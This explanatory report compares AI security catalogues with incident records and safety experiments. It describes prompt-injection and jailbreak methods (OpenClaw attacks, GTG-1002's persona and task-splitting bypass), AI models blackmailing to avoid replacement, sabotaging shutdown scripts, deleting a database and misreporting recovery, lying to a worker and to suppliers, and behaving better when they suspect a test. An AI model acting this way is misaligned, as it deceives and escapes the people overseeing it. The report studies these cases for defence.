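One of the two studies concerns attacks on AI systems, and the other concerns attacks carried out with AI. In an attack on an AI system, for example, a hidden instruction in an email could make Copilot leak files. In an attack carried out with AI, a criminal might have a chatbot write ordinary malware, and the victim may not use AI at all. MITRE built ATLAS for attacks on AI systems. Attacks carried out with AI mostly go into ATT&CK, since a stolen password does the same damage whether a person or a program stole it. A bank with no AI products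 can largely ignore ATLAS, but it still has to defend against hackers who use Claude.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can act on a user's computer and online accounts without constant supervision. Users extend it with "skills", add-ons that developers share through a public registry. On 9 February 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre that works with private companies, published an investigation of four attacks from the previous two weeks or so:

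| Date | How the attack starts | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | The attacker finds an OpenClaw control panel open to the internet | Passwords for connected services, and full control of the isolated environment in which the agent runs |
| 26 January | The user installs a skill that contains a hidden malicious prompt | The ability to run any code on the user's computer |
| 1 February | The user clicks a link to a malicious web page | The ability to turn off requests for confirmation, escape the isolated environment and run commands on the computer |
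| 3 February | The agent reads a web page with hidden instructions | Lasting control, because the instructions reappear in later system prompts and the agent takes new commands from the attacker's server |

The Center calls these incidents, but researchers found or demonstrated all four, and the report doesn't identify anyone who was attacked by a criminal. The first case comes closest to such an attack because the researcher found hundreds of real control panels that anybody could have opened.

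The Center broke each attack into ATLAS techniques and drew the attacks as paths on one graph. The recurring techniques were prompt injection (typed and hidden), getting the agent to use its tools, and changing the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, writes that the graph helped the team find "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on, presumably these three. A defender who blocks a step shared by several paths stops all of them.

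In the attack of 3 February, the web page imitates the markers that OpenClaw uses to control its model, so the model treats the page's text as genuine instructions. The model then calls a tool that can run commands without restriction, and the resulting script plants instructions for later sessions. A rule against using powerful tools while handling untrusted material would stop the attack however the page was worded. The Center recommends such a rule to counter several of the techniques, along with narrower permissions and human approval of the agent's actions.

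The attacker of 1 February could switch off human approval by changing the agent's configuration, so a reliable approval step would have to be somewhere the agent can't alter. The Center listed defences against configuration changes as "still under investigation", so it had no remedy yet for one of the three techniques it saw most often.

Four demonstrations in two weeks are weak evidence of what criminals usually do. The Center nevertheless treats technique maturity as a "proxy for real-world likelihood", a stronger claim than the labels support. The chokepoints are better supported because they depend on how the agent works. Researchers and criminals both have to get an agent to use a tool to make it delete files or send passwords.

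The Center also found seven new techniques and argues that traditional security models don't cover these attack paths. This is fair for the malicious skill, which contains instructions for the agent to act against its user and doesn't need a software flaw to work. But leaving a control panel open to the internet is an old mistake, and the one-click attack used a well-known type of web flaw and received an ordinary CVE number.

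### Incident sharing

The OpenClaw investigation relied on attacks that researchers had made public. In October 2024, MITRE opened a scheme for sharing incidents anonymously, which is meant to cover attacks that companies would otherwise not disclose.

It is hard to tell how well this has worked. In a May 2026 review of MITRE's work with companies, Cunningham and Dotter list new case studies and a first "rapid response report", apparently the one on OpenClaw, but don't say how many incidents companies have reported through the scheme. JPMorganChase, Citigroup and Verizon's business arm took part in the work they describe, and firms of that size may well know of attacks that no researcher has published.

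Anonymity probably brings in reports that MITRE would not otherwise receive, but it also makes them hard for outsiders to check. MITRE could publish totals for each technique without identifying anyone, which would help test whether under-reporting explains OWASP's low count of prompt injections.

### Anthropic's banned accounts

An AI company can see what attackers ask for while they are preparing, which victims usually can't. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. Anthropic banned others too, but only these had enough detail to analyse.

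Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. Anthropic's team summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques in it and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. If a user asked Claude to write a password-stealing program and then to hide it from antivirus software, the activity would probably count as both malware development and obfuscation. The team recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 of that version's tactics.

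| What the account holder used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or evading security tools | about 55% |
| Moving from one computer to others inside a network ("lateral movement") | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks, and few used it to find their way around a network they had already entered. The median account used 16 techniques. The number of techniques a person used was once a rough sign of skill, but Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20.

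Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points are for the person's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. Security specialists traditionally multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them, so an account with a zero can still get a substantial score. In one of the team's examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. If this user scored 0, 30 and 20 on the three factors, the product would be zero but the sum would be 50. This is one of the few places where a security team explicitly accounts for danger without bad intent, although somebody would still have to release the exploit.

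The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, which is plausible, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also write that the number of such attackers is growing, but the percentages can't establish this because they describe a group that Anthropic selected for the quality of its records.

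Their strongest marker of a high-risk account was lateral movement. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. But the team says lateral movement is among the most heavily weighted activities in the scoring, which may explain some of the difference.

A request for malware is also not an attack, and some of these people may never have used what Claude wrote. Guru and colleagues say their scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

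### Where ATT&CK fitted badly

The account with the highest possible score belonged to an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to hacking tools. The agent scanned the targets' systems, exploited a flaw in a web server to reach an internal network, collected passwords and keys, and used them to get further into the network. People set the strategy and directed the final download of stolen data, but the agent made many of the smaller decisions.

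In ATT&CK's terms, this was 30 techniques across 13 tactics, which looks unremarkable because several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. A table of techniques can look the same whether a person asks for 30 scripts over several months or an agent carries out 30 steps in an afternoon.

Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 observations to ATT&CK categories, but they found no entry for an agent that links the stages of an attack, decides what to try next or acts without a human. The perfect match rate is weak evidence that ATT&CK is otherwise complete, because the team was looking for ATT&CK techniques from the start. They propose new categories that span the existing tactics, and Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE.

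The techniques could reasonably stay as they are, because a defender who reads the logs sees the same login whether a person or an agent typed the password, and the same precautions apply. Anthropic's next misuse report, from September 2026, also gives little reason to expect entirely new methods. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* introduces the cyber cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". But an agent can work much faster than a person, so a company may have minutes to respond where it used to have days. Defenders need to know that a campaign can move this fast, and a label for the whole campaign would probably convey it better than another technique in the table.

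MITRE had added the GTG-1002 campaign to ATT&CK by version 19, released in April 2026. Its entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, reports about 30 targets and lists more than two dozen techniques, nearly all of them ordinary ones such as scanning for vulnerabilities and creating a hidden account. Two directly involve AI: obtaining access to it and using it to generate content. The entry's introduction also explains that the hackers got past Claude's safety limits by splitting the work into small tasks and inventing personas. They had to do this before they could use Claude against anyone else. This manipulation was an attack on an AI system, but none of the listed techniques covers it.

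### ATT&CK version 20

MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026 with techniques described in its notes as "AI-focused and AI-enabled". *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a report on a Japanese security news site, lists prompt injection and the theft of information through AI agents among the additions. These additions are a small part of the catalogue. Version 20 added a net five techniques and four sub-techniques to the corporate section, which had 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in the April release.

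The new version also includes the breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Drawing on research by the company Gambit Security, Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that one attacker broke into at least nine public bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The attacker combined manual methods with AI, took over hundreds of internal systems and stole 195 million citizen records. The breach fits the old division between the catalogues well.

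Prompt injection doesn't fit that division, since its target is a language model. ATT&CK now covers some attacks on AI as well as attacks that use it. This makes sense if intruders increasingly find AI assistants in the networks they enter, because an analyst tracking such an intruder would not want to switch catalogues partway through.

In September 2026, a hacking group attacked defenders' AI to get ordinary malware past them. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes how the group put a prompt injection inside a malicious script. Security teams often ask a language model to explain suspicious code, and the injected text about nuclear weapons was presumably there to make the model refuse. The attack would count as prompt injection in ATLAS and as evading defences in ATT&CK.

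This case is also better evidence of criminal or state use than the OpenClaw demonstrations. The fact that ATT&CK includes prompt injection is weaker evidence of such use than this case, because the curators can admit techniques that nobody has reported in a real attack. Anyone who adds up entries or cases from both catalogues will now count some of them twice.

### What these records miss

Anthropic could study only the people it caught. A careful attacker might spread a job over several accounts and make each request look like routine maintenance, as GTG-1002 did when it split its work into innocent-looking tasks. The low figure for lateral movement could therefore mean that few attackers use Claude for it, or that those who do are better at hiding. ATT&CK has a similar gap. MITRE's *Campaigns* warns that each entry contains only the techniques revealed by public reporting, so an attack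 that nobody noticed has no entry.

The 832 accounts also exclude activity on other companies' models. The Mexican attacker used both Claude and ChatGPT, so Anthropic and OpenAI could each see only part of the work. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account to ban. Investigators can partly make up for this by starting from the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns of "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar agent-based tools for testing network security. This supports Anthropic's point about autonomous attacks without relying on Anthropic's account records.

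Better detection and more sharing between companies would help with both gaps, but they would not add cases without an intruder. MITRE defines a campaign as a "grouping of intrusion activity" with common targets and objectives, and Anthropic began with accounts that had broken its rules, so the shop's over-generous refund bot would appear in neither record.

In its OpenClaw report, the Center lists as one weakness that the agent can carry out destructive operations without approval, even under the influence of old and untrusted memories. An attacker could plant such a memory, or the agent could misread an old note from its owner and delete the wrong folder. The missing approval step would allow the damage in both cases, but ATLAS would have a technique to record only if an attacker had planted the memory.

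Even when there is an intruder, the records tend to attribute the AI's actions to the intruder. The ATT&CK entry for GTG-1002 repeatedly says that "the adversary used Claude Code", even for steps that the agent apparently chose by itself. If an agent exceeded its operator's instructions and attacked an extra company, an analyst working from the victim's logs would probably list that company as another of the operator's targets.

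## Controlled experiments: misbehaviour without an attacker and OWASP's agent lists

Incident records rarely show how much of an agent's behaviour came from the agent and how much from an intruder. Experiments without an intruder can settle this. Since 2023, AI companies and research groups have run such experiments, putting models in invented situations and watching for lies, sabotage and disobedience. OWASP used some of the results in its guidance on agents, along with a well-known story about a test that never took place.

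### Two descriptions of T7

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) is a guide to 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17. OWASP published it in February 2025 and updated it that December to match its new top ten for agents. The contributors started from a diagram of a typical agent, with a model, memory, tools and perhaps other agents, and considered what could go wrong with each part. They also drew on earlier work by NIST, academics and security vendors. They could therefore include a threat because the design of agents made it plausible, without counting incidents.

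Readers find the threats that apply to their agent by answering six questions, such as whether it relies on stored memory or works with other agents. The first question is whether the agent chooses its own steps. If it does, the threats to consider include T7, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors".

OWASP describes T7 twice, and the descriptions conflict. In the summary table, T7 arises when agents develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input", and OWASP distinguishes this from hallucination, in which a model makes something up. In the detailed section, T7 occurs when "attackers exploit prompt injection vulnerabilities" or a model's tendency to bypass constraints in pursuit of a goal. None of the five scenarios that follow mentions an attacker. The mismatch may just come from a drafting habit, since the detailed sections on most other threats also begin with attackers exploiting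 something.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the shop's refund bot overpays because of instructions hidden in a review, the shop can stop it from reading reviews while it handles refunds. If the cause is the bot's training, the shop has to retrain or replace the bot and test how it treats customers who complain without good reason.

OWASP's remedies for T7 begin with training models to recognise and refuse harmful tasks. Most companies that build agents rent the model, so only their supplier can train it this way. They can apply the other remedies themselves, including logging and human confirmation of risky actions. These measures help whether the misbehaviour comes from an attacker or from the model itself.

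Some of OWASP's other advice only makes sense if there is an attacker. OWASP covers T7 and goal manipulation in the same set of instructions, whose first aim is to "prevent attackers from manipulating AI intent". One measure counts how often an agent requests a change to its goals. The refund bot has had the same wrong goal since training, so it would never request one. Elsewhere, OWASP suggests giving tired reviewers short AI-written explanations of each decision. If the agent might be deceptive, reviewers should also see the actual command, or at least get the explanation from a separate system.

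T13, "Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems", is a more conventional security threat. An adversary plants a malicious agent among a company's agents or takes one over. In one scenario, a compromised agent at a financial firm puts malicious logic into its output, and other agents pick it up and pass it on. OWASP recommends requiring several agents to agree before any of them takes a high-risk action. This should work well if an attacker controls one agent out of five. But if all five run on the same model, and that model learned bad behaviour in training, they may well agree on a bad action.

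### The Agentic Top 10

The Agentic Top 10 is dated 9 December 2025 on OWASP's website (OWASP, 2025). In a press release the next day, OWASP (2025) credited more than 100 contributors and a board of outside reviewers that included NIST. John Sotiropoulos, who co-led the work, says in his slides that the list was based on incidents and exploits "integrated with expert views", followed by a large public consultation (Sotiropoulos, 2026, in *Agentic Security*).

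The incidents in the table come from the launch article by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident in the launch article |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text gives the agent a new objective | EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | A destructive prompt in Amazon's coding assistant, Q |
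| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits or borrows more authority than it should have | None named |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The agent relies on malicious or altered tools, prompts or other agents | An exploit of the connector between agents and GitHub |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | A takeover of a computer running the agent AutoGPT |
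| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False material in the agent's memory distorts its later behaviour | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None named |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through agents that rely on each other | None named |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent too much | None named |
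| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent departs from its intended function and acts harmfully or deceptively | Replit's coding agent deletes a database |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these "are not theoretical risks", but they name an incident for only six of the ten. Four of the six (EchoLeak and the attacks on the GitHub connector, AutoGPT and Gemini) were the work of security researchers. In the Amazon case, a real intruder put a prompt telling the assistant to wipe users' computers into a published update, but OWASP says the prompt did not run as intended. The Replit deletion therefore seems to be the only one of the six in which an agent did real damage to a user, and it is also the only one without an attacker.

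Some of the other entries also allow for accidents. A cascading failure, for example, can start with a hallucination. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents shut down the network in response. Still, the press release stresses "how attackers can subvert agent capabilities", and most of the list is about that.

### Rogue agents

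The ambiguity in T7 carried over into ASI10 in the top ten. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author Chris Hughes sat on the review board, quotes OWASP's definition of ASI10 as "malicious or compromised AI agents" that deviate from their function or authorised scope and act "harmfully, deceptively, or parasitically". Read strictly, this excludes an agent that nobody built to do harm and nobody tampered with. Sotiropoulos's slides define the risk more broadly, as an agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised", and list gradual drift in behaviour as a possible cause. The launch article also links ASI10 to misalignment.

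The boundary with hijacked agents is clearer, at least in theory. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a vendor's guide, says the entry covers how an agent behaves once it has begun to diverge, while the intrusion that started the divergence belongs under another entry, such as goal hijack or supply chain. EchoLeak is a goal hijack because Copilot followed instructions in an email and would presumably have behaved normally without them. If Copilot had kept leaking files after someone deleted the email, it would have been a rogue agent. But the cause might then be a note in its memory, which falls under ASI06, so an analyst could need three entries to classify one attack.

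PointGuard AI lists scheming, hijacking of workflows, collusion, self-replication and reward hacking among the typical patterns. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the system's designers did not want. In one of OWASP's own scenarios, an agent meant to reduce cloud costs deletes the backups because storing them costs money. The over-generous refund bot fits here better than anywhere else in the security catalogues, despite the wording of the definition.

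A training course from another vendor, Snyk's *Rogue agents*, has a longer invented example. An agent called Indexer maintains a company's search index. It reads a planted memo suggesting that popular documents are the most valuable, and from then on it ranks documents by how often people open them. Hardly anyone opens security warnings, so they disappear from the search results, and staff miss a known vulnerability. Investigators find that Indexer used only approved tools and never exceeded its permissions. The example starts with an attack, but an agent could also confuse popularity with value without one, if its developers scored it on clicks.

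Snyk also compares rogue agents to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update reactivated old code. Nobody attacked the firm, but the trading program also could not deceive anyone or misunderstand its task. If ASI10 covers cases like this, then a large number of ASI10 incidents would be weak evidence that agents are often misaligned.

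Trend Micro had already suggested a better division of rogue AI in 2024: malicious systems, which attackers deploy; subverted systems, which attackers take over; and accidental ones, which result from human error or the limits of the technology. This would remove most of the confusion about attackers, but the accidental group still includes both a badly set permission and a model that has the wrong goal.

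OWASP's mitigations for ASI10, as Hughes summarises them, are logging, isolation, monitoring and fast containment. Monitoring is difficult because a rogue agent's individual actions can look legitimate, as SC Media notes in its report on the list. Snyk therefore recommends writing down which inputs, tools and outputs an agent's job requires, in a form that software can enforce. This would stop Indexer from reading files outside its approved collections, but not from giving security warnings a low score, since scoring documents is its job. To catch that, someone has to check regularly whether important documents still turn up in searches.

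Snyk advises companies to preserve a suspect agent's memory and recent actions after stopping it, so that investigators can tell what happened. The cause matters because restoring a clean copy should be safe if an attacker altered the agent, but if the fault lies in the model's training, the clean copy will have it too. In a later report, OWASP argues that safety and security cannot be separate disciplines once systems have autonomy and tools, according to Cybersecurity News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools*. That is clearly right for an investigator who doesn't yet know whether an attack or the model's training caused the problem.

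### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which means that nobody should change anything. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. He also reported that the agent had earlier created fake people and fake test results.

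The accounts from OWASP differ. In its guide, OWASP writes that the agent hallucinated a fake database and deleted the real one. Sotiropoulos writes that it hallucinated a maintenance task and deleted "Replit's production database". He also attributes the remark that the agent "hid it and lied about it" to Replit's chief executive. But the database belonged to Lemkin's app, and the remark appears to be Lemkin's too.

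OWASP's contributors have also filed the incident under three different categories. In September 2025, the project's incident tracker, as edited by almogbhl (2025) in *Update ASI_Agentic_Exploits_Incidents.md*, listed it under T7. In December, the guide listed it under supply chain attacks, which is odd because nobody had tampered with a component, and the launch article listed it under ASI10.

In the same month, Google's Gemini command-line agent misunderstood an instruction and wiped a user's directory, then admitted what it had done. The tracker lists this case under unexpected code execution. Since the two agents did similar damage, the Replit case seems to have counted as deceptive mainly because of what the agent told Lemkin.

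The deletion itself was probably an error. There is no sign that destroying the data was the agent's goal, and models sometimes fail to follow earlier instructions in long sessions. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked. This is poor evidence about the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible but false explanation of its behaviour.

The false statement about recovery is harder to judge. The agent may have known that Lemkin could restore the data and denied it. It seems at least as likely that it didn't know how Replit's backups worked, because the denial brought it no obvious benefit. The fake test results are a better candidate for misalignment. An agent whose training rewarded work that looked finished could learn that invented results earn as much reward as real ones. To find out, investigators would need to see the agent's reasoning before each false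 statement and rerun the session many times to see how often it behaved the same way.

Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from their live ones. This is a good remedy whatever the cause, and OWASP's guide also attributes the incident to the lack of separation. The incident is therefore quite good evidence for keeping the databases separate, but much weaker evidence for the launch article's claim that agents have begun to show misalignment and self-directed action.

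### Where T7's scenarios came from

OWASP gives no sources for the five scenarios under T7, but three of them are easy to recognise.

In one, an agent hires a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and pretends to have a vision impairment. OWASP calls this "real-world agentic deception". The example comes from a test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). A worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, asked the model whether it was a robot. The model, which the testers had asked to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had trouble seeing images.

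The worker was real and nobody had told the model to lie, but the model was less independent than OWASP's summary suggests. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, pointed out in *Did GPT-4 Hire and Then Lie to a Task Rabbit Worker to Solve a CAPTCHA?* (2023) that a human tester had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. The test shows that GPT-4 could come up with a lie to complete a task, but not that it could have planned and carried out the whole scheme.

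The insider-trading scenario closely matches an experiment in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023), a paper from Apollo Research. The researchers had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio for a struggling company. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger and had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It traded on the tip in about three quarters of the runs. It usually hid the real reason for the trade in its report to its manager, and when the manager asked directly, it usually denied having had inside information. The model broke the rules less often when the researchers reduced the pressure on it.

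The drone scenario is not based on an experiment. In OWASP's version, a drone in a military simulation "reportedly" treated its operator's abort command as an obstacle, with lethal results. The story comes from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force gave in London in May 2023. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the talk, published a summary in which a simulated drone killed its operator for interfering with its mission. After the story spread worldwide, Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken, that the scenario was a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that it had.

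OWASP's guide still included the story in December 2025, two and a half years after the correction. A thought experiment can explain a risk well, but OWASP's wording presents this one as a real event. ATLAS's rules would probably have prevented this error, because they require contributors to describe the steps of an actual attack or demonstration.

The two remaining scenarios are an agent that breaks rules to order restricted materials or make unauthorised trades, and an agent that manipulates its own availability targets to avoid being shut down. Neither has an obvious single source. The closest experiment to the second is probably Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), in which researchers gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100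 runs. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. The model may have been trying only to finish the problems, not to preserve itself, though the distinction may not matter much to a company that needs to switch off an agent.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, who tested 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, a model handles email at a fictional company and has an ordinary business goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It reads that the company is changing direction and that an executive plans to replace the model that afternoon. Other emails reveal that the executive is having an affair. No one has asked the model to do anything harmful or planted instructions in the emails.

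Many models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. The rates for five of them, over 100 runs each, were:

| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Researchers can change one thing in an experiment and run it again, which they can't do with a case like Replit's. When Lynch and colleagues removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the harmful behaviour disappeared in all the models. In other versions, either pressure alone was enough to make some models misbehave. The behaviour therefore depended on the situation rather than coming from a general tendency to blackmail anyone with a secret. This gives developers at least some idea of what to avoid.

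The researchers also told the models not to use personal affairs as leverage, which made blackmail less frequent but did not stop it. This matters to OWASP's readers because an instruction in the system prompt is the easiest defence for a company that rents its model. An email tool that lets the agent draft messages but requires a person to send them would have prevented the blackmail in every run.

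### Newer models

*Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has avoided blackmail in all runs of the same test. Anthropic also compared ways of training the behaviour out. In one model, training on examples of good conduct in situations much like the test reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the model also explained the values behind its choice reduced the rate to 3%.

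This is encouraging, partly because it suggests the models learned something more general than how to pass one test. But the blackmail scenario had already been famous for months, and a developer that knows exactly what a test looks for can hardly avoid working towards it, so good results on unfamiliar tests would be more convincing.

*Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes one such test by Andon Labs, a company that has models run simulated vending-machine businesses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it earned more than any earlier model. It lied to suppliers about other offers and coordinated prices with competitors. It also promised a customer a refund, then decided not to pay it, reasoning that it was better to keep the money. This is the reverse of what the over-generous refund bot did, but the cause is similar. Both models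 put the measure they had been given ahead of what a decent shopkeeper would want.

Whether this counts as misalignment depends on how literally one takes the instruction. A human employee told to "do whatever it takes" would normally understand that fraud was still off limits. But Andon Labs saw signs that the model had identified its setting as a simulation, and lying to imaginary suppliers harms nobody. The same result could come from a model that would cheat real customers or from one that lied only because it treated the task as a game.

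### Contrived tests and suspicious models

Critics often object that the story in the blackmail study is too neat. The model reads about its replacement and the affair at almost the same time, and it has few other ways to protect its goal. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge this and write that they knew of no such behaviour in real use. Language models are trained on a huge amount of fiction, in which a secret revealed early usually matters later, so the model may have continued the story in the most natural way.

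This is a good reason not to treat 96% as an estimate of how often agents blackmail people. The real frequency also depends on how often such a situation arises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten million agent sessions contains a comparable dilemma and that the model misbehaves in 96% of those. The risk in any one session would be negligible, but 100 million sessions a day would still produce nine or ten cases.

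Despite this objection, the results are relevant to security, because attackers also create contrived situations on purpose and could exploit weaknesses found in experiments that had no attacker. For example, someone who knows that an agent behaves badly when it expects to be replaced could send it a fake email about its replacement, which would contain no instruction for a filter to find.

Models that recognise a test are a more serious problem, because they could make the results wrong in either direction. Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 state whether it thought the scenario was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said the scenario was a test. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, tests understate the danger, and a newer model with a perfect score may just be better at recognising tests.

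The comparison isn't conclusive, because the researchers didn't assign the model's belief at random. A model that is about to do something harmful might be more likely to describe the situation as real, or both the action and the description might depend on which details it noticed. What a model writes about its beliefs may also differ from what drives its behaviour. But the gap is large enough that a developer shouldn't rely on an obviously artificial test that finds no misbehaviour.

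Companies that use agents can avoid part of the problem by testing them on their own records. The shop could replay last year's complaints through a copy of the refund bot, with the payment system disconnected, and count how many undeserved refunds it approves. These cases would look realistic because they happened. The test would probably never uncover blackmail, but it would find the fault that is costing the shop money.

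## The texts compared: attackers, accidents and misaligned models

Before Microsoft worked on the 2020 matrix of attacks, it published a list, written with Harvard researchers, that also covered accidents. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) combined 11 attacks and six other failures in one document because engineers, lawyers and policymakers could not keep up with the research. More than 200 papers on attacks alone had appeared in two years.

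### One list, then two

Kumar and colleagues call the attacks intentional failures, since an adversary causes them. In an unintentional failure, the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The shop's refund bot fits this well, since it earned high satisfaction scores, as the shop had trained it to, and gave away the shop's money. The examples below come from Kumar and colleagues, except for the refund bot and the photograph.

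| Unintentional failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The system earns its reward in a way its designers did not want | The refund bot pays everyone who complains |
| Side effects | It damages something else on the way to its goal | A robot moving a box knocks over a vase |
| Distributional shift | It can't adapt to conditions unlike those it knows | A program that has learned to avoid lava in a simulation fails after researchers move the lava slightly |
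| Natural adversarial examples | It misjudges an input that nobody has altered | A classifier mislabels an odd but genuine photograph |
| Common corruption | Everyday distortions confuse it | Fog makes an image recogniser much less accurate |
| Incomplete testing | Its developers never tried it in realistic conditions | They prepare for a doctored stop sign but not for one that the wind has knocked down |

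Kumar and colleagues described the attacks in more detail than the accidents. For each attack, they recorded whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, how much the attacker has to know, and whether the attacker breaks the traditional rules on access. For the six accidents, they recorded only that the "safety of the system" suffers. Microsoft then used the list to guide its engineers on threats and to help its incident responders classify vulnerabilities, so the attacks seem to have influenced the company's practice more than the accidents did.

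The *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) kept the attacks and dropped the accidents, except that a draft from 16 October includes common corruption as a way for an attacker to evade a model. The draft would cover a burglar who removes a light bulb to confuse a camera, but not a sunset that confuses the camera in the same way.

Neither organisation gave a reason for leaving out accidents when it announced the matrix. Microsoft wrote that the matrix was mainly for security analysts, but the same post still offered the 2019 list to engineers and policymakers, so the company hadn't abandoned the wider view. In MITRE's interview, Rodriguez said there would be "plenty of big problems ahead" that the project didn't address, and Clancy named deepfakes and algorithmic bias as weighty issues, but neither explained why the project left out reward hacking.

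### How safety researchers sort the risks

The example of the robot and the vase comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early attempt by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities to turn worries about AI into a research agenda. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended harm caused by a badly designed system. It describes five research problems and sorts them by what went wrong in the design.

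If the designer chose the wrong objective, the system may cause side effects or hack its reward. If the objective is right but impractical to check often, the problem is scalable supervision. The shop's manager could judge any refund, for example, but can check only a few a day, so the bot learns mostly from a substitute that is easier to collect, such as satisfaction scores. The other two problems concern the learning process. A system may do damage while it tries things out, which is the problem of safe exploration, or it may meet conditions it has never seen, which is distributional shift. In this scheme, harm comes from a model doing what a flawed design leads it to do, not from an attacker or an adversarial model.

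By 2025, researchers were treating the model itself as a possible adversary. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plans for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They identify four areas of risk:

- **Misuse:** the user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker might use it to attack critical infrastructure.
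- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It might give answers that survive human checking although it knows they are wrong.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without realising it. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the way several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and correcting any one of them would not have prevented it.

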